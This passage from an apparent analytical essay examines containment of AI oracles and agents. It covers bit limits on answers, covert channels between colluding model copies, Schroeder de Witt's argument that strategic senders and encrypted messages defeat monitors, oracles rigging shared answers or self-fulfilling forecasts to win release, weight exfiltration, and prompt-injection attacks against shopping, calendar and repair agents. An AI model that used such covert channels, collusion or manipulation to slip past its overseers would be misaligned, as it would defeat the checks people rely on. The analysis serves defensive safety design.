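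The thresholds protected classified data, and how much a slow leak matters depends on the data. The Center compared two cases. In one, a computer holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. A leak of 10,000 bits per second would release at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the Center considered negligible. In the other, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A leak of 0.1 bits per second, at the bottom of the official range of concern, would reveal a key in under 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that computer, five million times stricter than the limit for the images.

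Proctor and Neumann objected to tolerating slow leaks. They doubted that many security officers cared how quickly a secret got out rather than whether it did. They allowed some exceptions, such as battlefield information that stops being secret before a slow channel can deliver it. But if one yes-or-no answer is enough to compromise a system, a leak is tolerable only if secrecy needs to last a split second or the channel is extraordinarily slow. They suspected that the official tolerance was a concession to what engineers could then build, which seems right given where the numbers came from. Later US standards dropped the universal figures. The current catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), has a control on covert channels, and the text in CSF Tools' *SC-31* lets each organisation set its own maximum.

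Most narrow oracles would pass under the old thresholds. One that releases a yes or a no once a minute sends about 0.017 bits per second, well inside the range that needed no action under the Orange Book. If it could also refuse to answer and choose when to answer, it would send about 0.125, just above the rate at which the department wanted records. Yet if the slower oracle had seen one of those 64-bit keys, it could send all of it in 64 answers, or a little over an hour. A rate suits a leak that stays open for years, but an oracle's operators can cap the total by stopping after 100 questions, or after 20.

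## Turning a limit on bits into a limit on harm

Stopping an oracle after 20 yes-or-no questions caps its output at 20 bits, but someone deciding whether to use it needs to know how much harm those 20 bits could do. That depends on the baseline risk, which is the probability of harm if one of the permitted answers were picked at random. An oracle that always picks the worst answer can multiply that risk by at most the number of permitted answers.

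### Choosing the worst answer on the list

Suppose the operators permit N answers, and write h1 for the probability that the first one leads to harm, h2 for the second, and so on. The baseline risk p is the average of these probabilities:

p = (h1 + h2 + … + hN) / N.

The N probabilities therefore add up to N × p. None of them is negative, so none can exceed this sum. The probability of harm is at most N × p, whichever answer the oracle chooses. With k bits there are at most 2^k answers, so the limit is 2^k × p.

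The limit holds even if the oracle knows things that the operators don't, such as which bridge designs have a flaw, and chooses its answer accordingly. This is because the argument works for each design separately and therefore for the average over all designs. In the earlier bridge example, where one design in ten has a serious flaw, engineers who chose between yes and no by flipping a coin would build a flawed bridge 5% of the time. One bit can at most double this to 10%, which is the rate achieved by the oracle that wanted a collapse.

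The table gives the highest possible probability of harm for three baselines.

| Bits | Permitted answers | Baseline 0.000001 | Baseline 0.001 | Baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | No protection |
| 5 | 32 | 0.000032 | 0.032 | No protection |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | No protection | No protection |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No protection | No protection | No protection |

With a baseline risk of one in a million, even 10 bits leave the risk at about one in a thousand. At 20 bits the oracle has more than a million answers to choose from, so the baseline multiplied by the number of answers exceeds 1 and the calculation no longer limits the risk. With a baseline of 1/2, a single bit is enough to bring the product to 1. If one of the two reactor designs mentioned earlier is certain to fail, choosing by coin toss would lead to failure half the time, and a hostile oracle that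 knew which design was bad would cause it every time.

Operators can also start from the risk they will accept and calculate how many bits to allow. If they will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000,000, they can permit 100 possible answers, or about 6.6 bits.

The limit can overstate the danger. If all 32 drugs on a list were equally harmful, the oracle's choice would not matter and the risk would stay at p. But in many realistic cases the limit is close to the actual risk. Suppose each of the 32 drugs independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal side effect that ordinary testing would miss. The formula gives a risk of at most 3.2%. The probability that the list contains at least one such drug, which a hostile oracle could name, is 3.15%.

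If people can combine a series of answers, the assessor has to treat the series as one long answer. A hundred yes-or-no answers can come in about 10^30 different sequences, so the limit is informative only if harmful sequences are rarer than about one in 10^30. If each answer can cause harm only on its own, the operators can add the separate limits instead, which gives a much lower limit. With a baseline of one in a million per question, the total risk from 100 yes-or-no questions is then at most 0.0002. The sum is invalid if even one harmful plan uses two of the answers.

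### Estimating the baseline risk

The arithmetic is certain, so nearly all the doubt is about p, the probability that a random answer leads to an accident. Operators could try to measure p by giving readers random answers and counting the accidents. But even if no accidents occurred, they would need about 3 million trials to be 95% confident that p was below one in a million, and few questions come up that often. In practice, somebody has to go through the list of possible answers and judge what would happen if a reader acted on each one.

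This kind of test would also mislead the operators unless the readers believed the answers came from the oracle. Engineers who knew that a bridge's approval came from a coin toss would ignore it, so the test would show no danger. The relevant baseline is the risk when people act on a random answer, trusting it as much as they normally trust the oracle.

Adding harmless answers to the list doesn't lower the limit. Suppose a list of 10 contains one answer that is certain to cause harm and nine that are harmless, so p is 0.1 and the limit is 1. Adding 990 harmless answers lowers p to 0.001, but the list now has 1,000 answers, so the limit is still 1. The product N × p is the sum of the individual risks, so operators can lower it only by removing dangerous answers or making them less dangerous, as the second team does by rechecking approved bridges.

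The same proof works for losses instead of probabilities, as long as nobody offsets the losses with benefits. If acting on a random answer costs $1,000 on average, then acting on the worst of 32 answers costs at most $32,000 on average. This version is probably better for decisions where mistakes are common but usually cheap.

All this assumes that people wrote the list of candidates. If the system writes them, a random draw may already be dangerous, and there is disagreement about how much one more bit of selection could add to the danger.

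### What a hidden receiver can gain

A random answer is a sensible comparison for readers who believe what the oracle tells them. It is less useful for a hidden receiver, such as another copy of the model, because the assessor does not know the code they share and so cannot predict what the receiver would do with each answer. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, can avoid this problem. It treats a program as a channel that turns a secret into an output, and compares what an attacker can achieve before and after seeing the output.

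For some time researchers mostly measured such leaks with Shannon entropy, which gives the average number of bits an output reveals. Smith argues in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that a useful theory must also provide appropriate security guarantees. He describes two programs that leak about the same amount on average, although one gives an attacker a far better chance of guessing the secret.

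Suppose a secret consists of 80 random bits. One program prints the first 10 bits of the secret every time. Another usually prints nothing, but one time in eight it prints the whole secret. Both leak 10 bits on average. An attacker with a single guess has about one chance in 10^21 of naming the secret after the first program runs, and one chance in 8 after the second. Smith's preferred measure, min-entropy leakage, compares the attacker's chance of guessing correctly in one try before and after the program runs. It gives 10 bits for the first program and 77 for the second.

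An assessor should be wary of reports that give only the average number of bits an oracle sends. Counting every answer the oracle could give is safer, because that count includes the rare answer that reveals everything.

An attacker may not need the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function g assigns a value from 0 to 1 to each combination of an action w by the attacker and a true secret x. It can reward a guess that is nearly right, a guess at one part of the secret, or success within three tries. Write π(x) for the probability of secret x before the program runs, and C(x, y) for the probability that the program prints y when the secret is x. The best expected gain without the output is

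V(before) = max over w of Σx π(x) g(w, x),

and the best expected gain with it is

V(after) = Σy max over w of Σx π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log2 of V(after) / V(before).

By the Miracle Theorem, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) state it in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, a channel's min-capacity is an upper bound on its g-leakage for every prior π and every gain function g. The min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage that any prior can produce. It equals the base-2 logarithm of the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest value of C(x, y) over all inputs x.

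To bound V(after), we can replace each C(x, y) in its formula with the largest value it takes for output y. Gains are never negative, so this cannot lower the total. The new value doesn't depend on x, so it can move outside the inner sum, leaving V(before) inside. V(after) is therefore at most V(before) times the sum of these largest values. Each is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so a channel with N possible outputs can multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most N.

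This is the same factor as for a harmful answer, but it now applies to the receiver's best chance of success without a message. Without one, the copy of the oracle in the contractor's purchasing system would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the engineers suspected anything, and one bit can make it certain. If it needs a 64-bit encryption key instead, one bit raises its chance of a correct guess from 1 in 2^64 to 1 in 2^63, which is still negligible. The assessor doesn't have to know the code in either case, because the theorem covers every way of using the outputs.

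The capacity limit also covers secrets that the program never handles directly. A bridge oracle with no file on the engineers' suspicions may still have inferred them from how the engineers phrase their questions. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity is an upper limit on what it reveals about an apparently unrelated secret, whatever correlations the attacker knows about.

But a ratio is of little use to an assessor without the baseline. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. For an attacker who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, still practically zero. For an attacker who needs only one, it rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. The leak is 10 bits in both cases, so an assessor would be wise to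 record the baseline and the final probability side by side. Alvim and colleagues suggest looking at the difference between the two probabilities as well as the ratio, particularly when the gains are in money and an attacker has to decide whether the attack is worth its cost.

### Spending the only bit on the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt worries about a case similar to that of the attacker who is happy with any account. He supposes that the billing software is too complicated for Lampson's customer to recompute her bill, so she can check only that the amount looks roughly plausible. She can still estimate the most information the bill could carry, but he argues that she may learn very little from this estimate about how badly a leak could hurt her.

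Rounding every bill to one of ten amounts limits the program to leaking 3.3 bits per bill. If it leaks a random piece of her records, that might reveal only one digit of a phone number. But a strategic sender would look through the records for the most damaging fact, perhaps that she is about to default on a loan, and could send it in 1 bit. The receiver would know which fact the bit refers to from the common knowledge the two systems share. Schroeder de Witt's other examples of such facts are whether a person has a particular diagnosis or belongs to a protected category.

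He does not claim that the classical limits on leakage are false, only that they stop implying a limit on harm once the sender is strategic. In his account, any one of three conditions restores the connection:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

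An assessor will struggle to show that a capable system is not strategic, for the same reason that its goals are hard to establish. The condition about having little in common seems doubtful for two copies of one model, because copies often chose the same answer in the coordination experiments. The condition also applies only to hidden receivers. The engineers who ask about the bridge can be misled without a shared convention, because they decided what "yes" would mean when they wrote the question.

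The remaining condition, on capacity, is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because falling below the threshold reduces the harm without removing it. Suppose operators flip a quarter of an oracle's yes-or-no answers at random. The capacity falls to 0.19 bits, below the 1 bit needed to convey a fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Yet a receiver who sees one answer will still be right 75% of the time instead of 50%. The Miracle Theorem gives the correct figure. The largest probability for each of the two answers is 0.75, and their sum, 1.5, is the factor by which the receiver's chance of being right can grow.

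The condition is also very demanding for rare facts. If one person in a thousand has a certain illness, learning whether a given person has it provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average. To bring the capacity of a yes-or-no channel below that, operators would have to flip about 44% of the answers, and nobody would consult an oracle that was wrong so often. Schroeder de Witt reaches a similar general conclusion, writing that against a strategic sender, the condition amounts to removing the channel altogether.

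His argument is consistent with the 2^k limit. In his examples the baseline is high, because a fact with two possible values is easy to guess, and the limit then allows one bit to do almost all the damage. When the baseline is low, the limit is effective against even the most strategic sender. His paper would be more useful to an assessor if it separated these cases by baseline. He does draw roughly the same distinction when he says that ordinary capacity reduction often works if the harm is spread over many bits of a record.

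He discusses quantitative information flow and says that its models take the attacker's goal as given, whereas strategic agents may choose whichever fact does the most harm. This fairly describes how people use the models, but it is a weaker objection to the theorem, which holds for every gain function. Agents who choose their own goal still can't exceed the factor of 2^k. However, the assessor loses the baseline, because they can't calculate V(before) for a goal they haven't thought of. An assessor who has considered keys and passwords but not the loan default will calculate a very small value when the true one is much larger.

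The problem also probably predates learnt systems. A spy who writes a program to steal data will tell it to take the most valuable item first. Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer the credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record, but that is true only when the leak is accidental. The US government's manual on covert channels already set a much stricter limit for encryption keys than for pictures of crops. With a capable AI system, however, nobody has to choose the target in advance, because the system can read the data and pick out something that no programmer foresaw.

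The argument mainly gives an oracle's operators a reason to examine the system's inputs as well as its outputs. If the bridge oracle has no access to the contractor's accounts and cannot infer what they contain, its one-bit answer can't reveal anything about them.

### Whether more capable monitors restore the balance

Schroeder de Witt argues that more capable AI helps both the agents using a covert channel and the people guarding it, but not equally. A better monitor could interpret messages more accurately, probe the systems more effectively and find covert channels that people had missed. But the defender's gains are mostly in interpretation, probing and capacity reduction, and he thinks agents can counter each of these. They can obscure their messages to prevent interpretation, authenticate them so that an overseer posing as an accomplice gets no reply, and get around capacity reduction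 by choosing the one fact that matters. Greater capability also directly helps agents build channels and agree on conventions. He adds that the skills this takes, such as planning, writing software and understanding what others are likely to do, are the same ones that make the systems worth buying.

The reply is strongest for long texts. He cites cryptographic schemes that, under certain assumptions about what the sender and receiver share, hide messages so that no monitor with realistic computing power could detect them just by reading. A more intelligent monitor would do no better. None of the schemes offers a general guarantee against a monitor that alters the messages, though he notes that agents could resend whatever got damaged.

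It is weaker for the narrow oracle. A one-word answer has no room for obscure phrasing or proof of identity. A 16-bit check like the one in Simmons's example would use 16 of an oracle's 20 yes-or-no answers. Because a bare "yes" looks the same whoever sends it, operators could also substitute their own answer and watch how a suspected receiver behaved.

He also assumes part of what he wants to show about capacity reduction. Choosing the most damaging fact defeats a small capacity only if a very damaging fact fits within it, which depends on the system and its data. A defender can also use extra capability to check designs rather than to monitor. A better checking system can catch 99% of flawed designs instead of 90%, which lowers the baseline directly, whatever the oracle and its receiver have agreed. Schroeder de Witt himself concludes that designers may need to bound the harm even where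 they cannot guarantee confinement, which is easier with more capable tools.

The paper contains no measurements of which side gains more, so the asymmetry it argues for is plausible but not demonstrated. The argument is reasonable for systems that exchange pages of text. For an oracle with a short list of answers, it gives little reason to think that better systems will make the defender's position worse, except that a more capable sender is more likely to know a damaging fact.

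### Short messages on slow channels

Two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory had warned much earlier, for a different reason, that a small capacity could be misleading. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that carries one bit per use without errors, but each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first bit takes 1 unit of time, so sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 units. Engineers usually define the capacity of a channel like this as its rate over an unlimited period. That capacity is zero, because n / (2^n − 1) shrinks towards zero as n grows, even though the channel can deliver a 4-bit message without errors in 15 units of time.

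If the unit is a second, the same channel sends 10 bits in about 17 minutes and 20 bits in 12 days, but 30 bits would take 34 years. Its capacity of zero correctly means that nobody will get a long file through it, but doesn't rule out a short message, and 10 bits may be all that a receiver needs. In Moskowitz and Kang's other example, a channel transmits 100 bits in its first moment and only noise after that, and its capacity is still zero.

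They proposed that designers of secure systems also state a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a covert message the system may tolerate, how quickly it may get out, and how accurate it may be. They intended it to supplement the capacity figure and to be stricter for more sensitive data. They did not supply numbers, so someone has to set the limits before the criterion can be used as a test. For a bridge oracle, an assessor might write that even a 1-bit message is unacceptable if it is more than 60% accurate, however slowly it gets out.

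The 2^k limit avoids the trap they describe because k is the total number of bits, not a rate. After 15 seconds their slowing channel has delivered one of 16 messages, so it can multiply a receiver's chance of success by at most 16, whatever its long-run capacity.

Their paper also shows that suppressing a channel with noise can greatly slow honest work. In one type of database, an update goes through only if every user with a copy votes to accept it. A hostile program can send a 1 to an accomplice by voting no. Designers can obscure this signal by making every user occasionally vote no at random, but this also blocks honest updates. With 15 users who each vote no 10% of the time, Moskowitz and Kang's formulas imply that an honest update needs about five attempts, and the covert channel still carries about 0.15 bits per attempt. At 30%, the channel carries only about 0.005 bits per attempt,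 but an honest update needs about 211 attempts. An oracle that gave random answers to protect its users would involve much the same trade-off between security and usefulness.

### A missile's location and a model's weights

The American plan to hide missiles shows how little information a damaging message may need. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), 100 missiles would be spread across 1,000 launch sites, and trucks would constantly drive between the sites carrying either a missile or a dummy load. A sealed unit at each site, with a sensor and a cryptographic module built by the Soviet side, would report "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum, which could carry a hidden message.

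Naming a particular site in Simmons's case takes about 10 bits, but an attacker who wanted to find any missile could manage with fewer. One site in ten holds a missile, so if the two sides had agreed on 16 sites beforehand, at least one of them would be occupied more than 80% of the time, and 4 bits would be enough to identify it. A complete map of all 100 missiles takes about 465 bits, less than a short paragraph of English could carry. According to Simmons, hidden channels in digital signatures began with room for only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could potentially conceal a couple of hundred, so three signatures could hold the map.

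A stolen map would have become useless after a few more truck journeys, which would have offered some protection. The small message criterion takes this kind of limit into account, unlike a simple count of bits. The US National Security Agency reportedly thought that the attack worked in theory but would be easy to prevent. The plan never went ahead, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some details of the story are uncertain. ScienceBlogs reports that a reader familiar with the missiles of the period doubted the treaty background and suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the later MX Peacekeeper, which would not change the arithmetic.

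Stealing an AI model requires far more data. A model's weights are the numbers it learnt in training, and a large model may have a terabyte of them, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares this with smaller secrets, assuming an oracle that answers one yes-or-no question a minute and has no other way to send information.

| Secret | Bits | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer will default | 1 | 1 minute |
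| One launch site out of 1,000 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| An encryption key | 256 | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| A map of 100 missiles in 1,000 sites | 465 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 15 million years |

A limit on outgoing data can therefore protect weights even when it is far too loose to keep a missile site secret. If a laboratory allowed a million bits per second to leave the computers that hold the model, a thief would need about three months of continuous transfer to copy a terabyte, and the staff would have a good chance of noticing. Copying a compressed version a quarter of the size would still take more than three weeks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described limits of this kind in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter security and deployment measures.

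This is the favourable case in Schroeder de Witt's account, because even a million bits of the file are of little use without the rest. But the limit protects only the file. A paragraph describing an unpublished training method might take 500 bits and could help a competitor a great deal. And if someone had already smuggled out an encrypted copy of the weights, they would need only the 256-bit key, which the yes-or-no oracle could send in an afternoon.

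## Restricting answers to a fixed list

Operators can limit how many bits an answer carries by writing down every permitted answer before they ask the question, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no", or it can name every company on a stock exchange.

Operators who want more general answers can limit length instead. They estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm, and permit only messages shorter than K. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K, and a single figure is unlikely to suit every question. K is 1 bit if operators ask whether to connect the oracle to the internet, because "yes" is dangerous, but a 5-bit answer is unlikely to free the oracle if they ask which of 32 alloys resists rust best.

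A length limit also leaves the oracle more choice than it seems to. If K is 20 bits and the oracle may decide how long its message is, it has 2^20 − 1 possible messages, almost as many as if every message were exactly 20 bits. Requiring exactly 19 bits halves the number. A written list is safer than either rule, because people can read 32 entries beforehand but not half a million.

A fixed list excludes any answer its writers didn't think of. If the best alloy is missing, the oracle can only name the best of the others, and nobody learns that a better one exists. With a "none of these" option, the oracle can indicate that something is missing, but not what. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering prizes for good questions to put to a restricted oracle, Armstrong noted that users also lose the long discussions in which they could clarify their terms.

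### Settling the reward after each question

The permitted answers and the reward together define the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke require an episodic reward, so each question is a separate episode that ends when the operators give the reward.

In their example, operators ask which company's shares will perform best over the next week. They act on the answer, watch the market for a week, and then pay the reward. If r(o) is the final rank of the named company, with 1 for the best, a possible reward is

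R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second and 0 for the worst.

This formula does not quite match the question. Suppose company A has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last, while company B is certain to come second. The average reward is 0.4 for naming A and 0.75 for naming B, so the oracle names B, even though B cannot come first. Operators who want the company most likely to come first should set the reward to 1 for naming the best company and 0 for naming any other.

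An episodic reward also rules out some useful questions, or at least distorts the answers. Engineers can't wait fifty years to find out whether a bridge lasts. They would have to reward the oracle based on an estimate, such as a year of load tests, and the oracle would then choose the design that does best in those tests. A longer episode allows a better estimate, but it also gives the answer more time to change what the operators are measuring.

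Some answers are hard to judge even afterwards. If operators fund only the research project that the oracle recommends, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. *Contest* applies the same idea to a million projects on AI safety, judged after a year. This scoring method works, but a choice among a million is about 20 bits, so the 2^k limit gives little protection unless dangerous projects are extremely rare. The oracle would also get as much reward for a project that only impressed the judges as for one that was good. A shortlist of 32 projects would be much safer, but people would then have to do most of the searching themselves.

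### Predictions that make themselves true

As with the stock prediction described earlier, a low-bandwidth oracle's answer can affect its own score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving an answer does not change which answer is best. To define this, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which stands for silence. The condition is

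arg max over o′ in L of E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max over o′ in L of E(R(o′)).

The left side is the answer that would score best for the oracle if nobody heard it, and the right side is the one that scores best when people hear it.

Suppose the list has three companies, and the oracle earns 1 if the company it names does best and 0 otherwise. The table gives each company's chance of doing best.

| Company | Oracle silent | Oracle names it, few investors listen | Oracle names it, many investors listen |
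|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Small | 10% | 20% | 90% |

If few investors listen, the answer shifts the odds a little, but the large company is still the best one to name, so the condition holds. If many listen, they can easily push up the price of the small company, and naming it earns 0.9 instead of 0.7. The oracle then names a company that would probably have done badly, and is right nine times in ten. The problem would not be visible in its record, which looks better than that of an honest forecaster who is right 60% of the time. The short list still helps, since the oracle can promote only one of three companies.

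Questions whose answers nobody can influence avoid this. In an entry in *Contest*, an oracle answers "yes" or "no" to whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area in a given period. "No" earns nothing. "Yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't, where p is a threshold that the operators choose. An oracle that puts the chance at q can expect q/p − 1 from saying yes, so it says yes only if q is greater than p. With a threshold of 5%, a correct warning earns 19 and a false alarm loses 1. People may leave the area because of the warning, but that doesn't affect whether the earthquake happens.

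The same scheme would fail for a warning that people can act on. If engineers ask which of ten bridges will collapse first, and then close the one the oracle names, that bridge won't collapse and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle would do better to name a bridge it expects them to leave open. The engineers should instead ask which bridge has a cracked beam, because an inspection can confirm the crack without changing it.

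### A 10-bit answer from two 5-bit oracles

Whether two oracles can safely supply 5 bits each of a 10-bit answer depends on when the operators can check the first half. Suppose the operators want to make an adhesive from one of 32 resins and one of 32 hardeners, which gives 1,024 possible mixtures. They ask one oracle for the resin and another for the hardener. Every ingredient is safe by itself, but one mixture gives off a poisonous gas. Both oracles would gain if the operators made that mixture, perhaps because the accident would lead to the oracles' release.

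If the right resin is the only one that survives heating to 200 degrees, the operators can test the first answer on its own. They reward the first oracle based on that test, end its episode, and only then ask for the hardener. The first oracle then has no reason to name the resin in the poisonous mixture unless it is also the right one. Testing the resin after asking the second question would be too late, even if nobody had mixed the ingredients yet.

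If the resin's quality can be measured only in the finished adhesive, neither oracle can receive its reward until both have answered. Suppose each oracle gets a reward of 1 for a good adhesive and 100 for the accident. The first oracle does better by naming the dangerous resin if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the second will name the matching hardener. In the experiments described earlier, two copies of a language model often picked the same obvious option, at a rate far above 1%. If the second oracle can see the first one's answer, it doesn't have to guess.

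Armstrong and O'Rourke write that there is no problem if operators can verify the first half. This is right about collusion, but the correct resin might also be the one in the poisonous mixture, and the second oracle could then complete that mixture alone. Since the operators would already know the resin, they could check the 32 remaining mixtures before asking the second oracle. If they couldn't verify the first half, they would have to check all 1,024 mixtures to make the process safe.

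Many valuable questions cannot be split this neatly. A drug or machine part often has to be complete before anyone can test it, and in those cases the operators are limited to a single short answer.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, places no limit on length and relies on the oracle having nothing to gain from its readers. After the oracle answers, a random event decides what happens next. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, perhaps 1% of the time, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

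R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity that the operators asked about, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score. An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle earns rewards only when it has no readers.

The score must be a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle does best on average by giving the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses 0 or 100 points, an average of 50. Other rules come from the formula S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex function with derivative g′.

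The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people hear a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learns to predict 6, and the company makes 7.8 if people hear the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when the public did.

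An oracle that earned its reward from public forecasts would behave differently. If it forecast a profit of 10.5 for the same company, the actual profit would be 4.2 plus 6.3, or 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to inflate anything, but its forecast is wrong by 1.8, which makes it less useful to a reader who needs to know the actual profit.

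The design has other drawbacks:

- The operators can ask only about things that the automatic system can score. For a medical treatment, someone has to carry out the trial whenever an erasure occurs.
- If the oracle learns only from erasures, and they happen 1% of the time, 500 lessons take about 50,000 questions.
- After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to another oracle. The first oracle might expect people to read the second one's answer, and its prediction would then no longer describe a world without oracles.

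The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate people even without a bit limit, but its honest predictions can still be dangerous to read. One entry in *Contest* asks the oracle to predict the message that the operators would want to send back from a week in the future. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it might write the message itself, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the present. If oracles' prediction periods overlap, such a message could pass from one oracle to the next and arrive from decades ahead. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the person who found this flaw won $150.

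A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days whenever one that looks N days ahead has an erasure. That would break the chain, but a message could still travel back one step. Operators who need only a number may as well limit the answer to a number, which protects them from a hostile message and has almost no downside.

### Combining the two designs

Another entry in *Contest* turns a low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. The oracle picks an answer o from the usual list. If there is no erasure, people read o and the oracle earns nothing. If there is an erasure, the operators pick an answer l from the list at random, act on it, and work out the reward R(l) that l would have earned. The oracle receives R(l) if its hidden answer matches l, and minus infinity if it doesn't.

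As written, this reward can't guide the oracle. With 32 permitted answers, it has a 31 in 32 chance of a mismatch whatever it says, so every answer has an average reward of minus infinity. Setting the reward for a mismatch to 0 solves the problem, as long as R is never negative. The oracle's average reward in an erasure is then 1/32 of what its answer would get if people followed it, so the best answer still has the highest average reward. But if erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle gets a useful score only about once in 3,200 questions.

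The scheme is attractive because operators can ask a series of such oracles for parts of a longer answer. The entry's example is advice on building a better computer processor. Each oracle normally shuts down without a reward before the next one starts, so it can't benefit from the next one's answer. If an erasure occurs, the operators stop and judge a processor built with the advice they have so far. With 20 oracles and a 1% chance of erasure each time, they would receive the whole series 82% of the time. For the adhesive, they would still need a way to score a resin without its hardener, but would rarely have to do so.

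But twenty 5-bit answers add up to 100 bits, so almost all the protection comes from the rewards. The entry concedes that the combined oracle is no safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth one. In the example of the three companies, if the operators drew the small company at random and announced it, investors would still push up its price, so that company would still be the best answer. The proposal did not win a prize. It seems most useful where scoring an answer takes a lot of resources and nobody can influence the outcome.

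### Typed outputs in language-model agents

Developers of AI agents have arrived at a similar restriction for a different reason. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as buying goods or running commands on a computer. An attacker can put instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. This is called prompt injection. One defence splits the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but can't act, and a privileged model, which takes the actions without seeing that text.

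In the strictest version, the privileged model can pass on the quarantined model's output but can't read it. This is enough to deliver an email summary to a user, but not to fix a bug, because a model that can't learn anything from the bug report has to guess what is wrong. Similarly, *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that agents that commit to a whole plan before seeing any untrusted information are less suitable for long tasks like software engineering, where an agent has to keep checking results and changing its approach.

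*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly less restrictive design. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, Booleans (true or false) and choices from a list the designer has vetted, but no free text. An assessor can treat the quarantined model as the oracle and assume that whoever wrote the untrusted text may control its answers.

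They tested this on three agents. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. For a calendar agent, the model turned emails into a list of proposed time slots. For a software repair agent, it turned a bug report into a bug category, a rough size for the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. The attackers instructed the shopping agent to leave the product's page, the calendar agent to reveal private appointments, and the repair agent to create an unrelated file.

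| Agent | Tasks completed with free text | Tasks completed with typed outputs | Attacks that succeeded with free text | Attacks that succeeded with typed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce the first two agents' performance, but their tasks were probably well suited to it. The shopping test had no reviews of its own, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some, and the agent's score depended on whether the product matched the request. The wording of the reviews probably contained little that the agent needed. A calendar agent mainly needs to know which times are free, and a list of slots is enough for that. The repair agent, which used GPT-5.2, is a harder test because bug reports describe problems in ordinary language. It fixed 81 of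 180 bugs with the restriction and 123 without it, a drop of about a third. Designing its output format also took considerable trial and error.

Typed outputs can still carry a lot of information. The repair agent's format has 52 categories of bug, three sizes of repair and eight possible roles for each place in the code. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,000 lines each, every place that the quarantined model points to carries about 34 bits, and a report with five of them carries about 177 bits. A number with no upper limit can encode a whole page of text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of decoding, and a privileged model that treats a number only as a number won't read an instruction in it, but a receiver that knew the code could. An assessor who is worried about such receivers should insist on a range for each number, such as the 0 to 10 range for reviews,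 and then count the possible combinations.

A value of the right type can also be misleading. Suppose a false bug report identifies the line of code that checks passwords as the fault. The quarantined model passes on the correct file and line number for that check, and the privileged model may then weaken it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception, and their attack figures don't measure it. The shopping agent has some protection because it uses the median score, which one dishonest review among nine can move only as far as a neighbouring score. The repair agent lacks this protection because it works from a single report.

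### Answers that are only probabilities

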